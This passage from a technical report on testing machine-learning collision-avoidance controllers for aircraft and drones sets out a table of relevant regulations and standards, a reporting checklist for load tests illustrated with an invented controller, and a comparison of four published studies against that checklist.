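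SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, are jointly drafting a standard for developing machine-learning systems. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published a roadmap for AI safety assurance in 2024. It favours introducing AI gradually and distinguishes systems that stop learning before they enter service from those that continue to learn.

Automated driving already has binding rules. UN Regulation 157 covers cars that keep their lane on motorways without the driver's input, and EU Regulation 2022/1426 covers fully automated vehicles. Both require the vehicle to recognise when it is leaving the conditions it was designed for and to respond safely, if necessary by stopping. If a manufacturer includes traffic density among those conditions, the vehicle needs a way to measure it.

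| Document | Status | Binding? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | In force since August 2024, with duties phased in | Yes, but it reaches aviation mainly through aviation rules |
| EASA's NPA 2025-07 | Proposal; responses to comments pending in September 2026 | No |
| EASA's concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Draft guidance, June 2026 | No |
| EASA's special conditions | In use for some certification projects | Yes, for the product concerned |
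| SAE ARP6983 / EUROCAE ED-324 | Still a draft in 2025 | No; a finished standard binds only if a rule or contract requires it |
| FAA roadmap | Published in 2024 | No |
| UN Regulation 157 | In force since 2021 | Yes, for vehicle approval in countries that apply it |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | In force since 2022 | Yes, for vehicle approval in the EU |

### A reporting checklist

A report on a load test should let readers work out whether the results apply to their own traffic. The last column shows what the report on the invented controller might contain.

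| What to report | Why | Invented controller |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training and test loads, with units and separation minimum | "High density" means little without them | Trained with about 10 aircraft present; tested at 3 to 36 an hour; 5 nautical miles |
| Demand and resulting density | A slow controller crowds its own sector | At 24 an hour, 17.6 present, compared with 16 without delays |
| Runs and failures at each load | An overall average depends on the traffic mix | 20,000 hours per load; 9, 6, 4, 11, 19 and 210 hours with a loss |
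| Intervals | A low failure count may be luck | 95% upper bounds of 0.46 to 0.91 per 1,000 hours at the loads that passed |
| Training seeds | One good policy doesn't show that the training method is reliable | Five seeds; developer chose one policy before the sweep, using separate traffic |
| Comparison methods | They help separate hard traffic from a weak controller | Geometric rule, tuned at each load |
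| Treatment of failed vehicles | Removing them makes the remaining traffic easier | They stay in the simulation |
| Excluded scenarios | Leaving out hard cases can make a controller look safer | None up to 30 an hour; at 36, tester replaced 140 hours before the test because aircraft entered too close together |
| Efficiency costs | A controller can avoid losses by delaying everyone | Average delays of 0, 1, 1, 4, 8 and 15 minutes |
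| Load at which the controller fails | It shows how much margin there is above the operating limit | Fails at 30 an hour; operating limit is 20 |

Testers should state in the report what they didn't measure. If they leave the number of excluded scenarios blank, for example, readers can't tell whether there were none or nobody counted them.

### The checklist applied to four studies

The table below covers the four aircraft and drone studies that this report uses most for its examples of load, search and position errors. The "Guo and colleagues" column refers to their 2023 study, and the "Zongo and Wei" column refers to their study of position errors.

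| Item | Groot and colleagues | Aziz and Wei | Guo and colleagues | Zongo and Wei |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loads and separation minimum | Trained at 25 to 300 and at 2,000 drones per square nautical mile; tested at 25 to 300; 50 m | 1 to 20 aircraft per episode in training; 1 to 20 or 1 to 10 in tests; 5 nautical miles | 30 aircraft per test episode; 3 nautical miles; controller's training load omitted | About 65 drones per test episode; 100 m; training load omitted |
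| Demand and density | Formula for entry interval, and average number present | Entry spacing and most aircraft present; average number present omitted | Entry spacing; number present omitted | Entry rate and number present omitted |
| Runs and failures | Loss rate at each density; number of runs omitted | 1,000 episodes; failure rates by traffic group, but not episodes per group | 200 episodes per setting in the tests with hostile aircraft, with average failures; one traffic level | 100 episodes per setting, with average failures; one traffic level |
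| Intervals | None in the table of loss rates | ± values, without a definition | None | Standard errors in graphs, none in the table |
| Training seeds | Omitted | Three per network | Omitted | Omitted |
| Comparison methods | No avoidance and a geometric rule | An earlier learned network | Random actions and random settings | The policy without a filter |
| Failed vehicles | No explicit statement | Removed after a near mid-air collision or when 20 minutes overdue | Hostile aircraft's flight ends after a failure; others omitted | Omitted |
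| Excluded scenarios | Results from the outer 500 m left out | Some flights on random routes end early; number omitted | None reported | None reported |
| Efficiency costs | Duration and horizontal distance of altitude changes | Time near desired speed | Omitted | Longer flights mentioned but not measured |
| Load at which the controller fails | No pass limit; possible lower density limit discussed | No pass limit | No load sweep | No load sweep |

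Guo and colleagues were searching for failures, and Zongo and Wei were comparing ways to handle position errors, so neither study needed to test a range of traffic loads. Their results therefore can't support a claim about other traffic levels. Groot and colleagues have made their code and data public, so readers may be able to recover some of the missing details.

The number of runs matters most when an operator uses published results to set a limit. Suppose the operator would tolerate 10 losses of separation per 1,000 altitude changes. Groot and colleagues' learned policy had 6.4 per 1,000 at a density of 100. If that rate came from 20,000 independent altitude changes, its upper bound would be about 7.4, and the policy would pass. If it came from only 1,000, the bound would be about 12, and the policy would fail.
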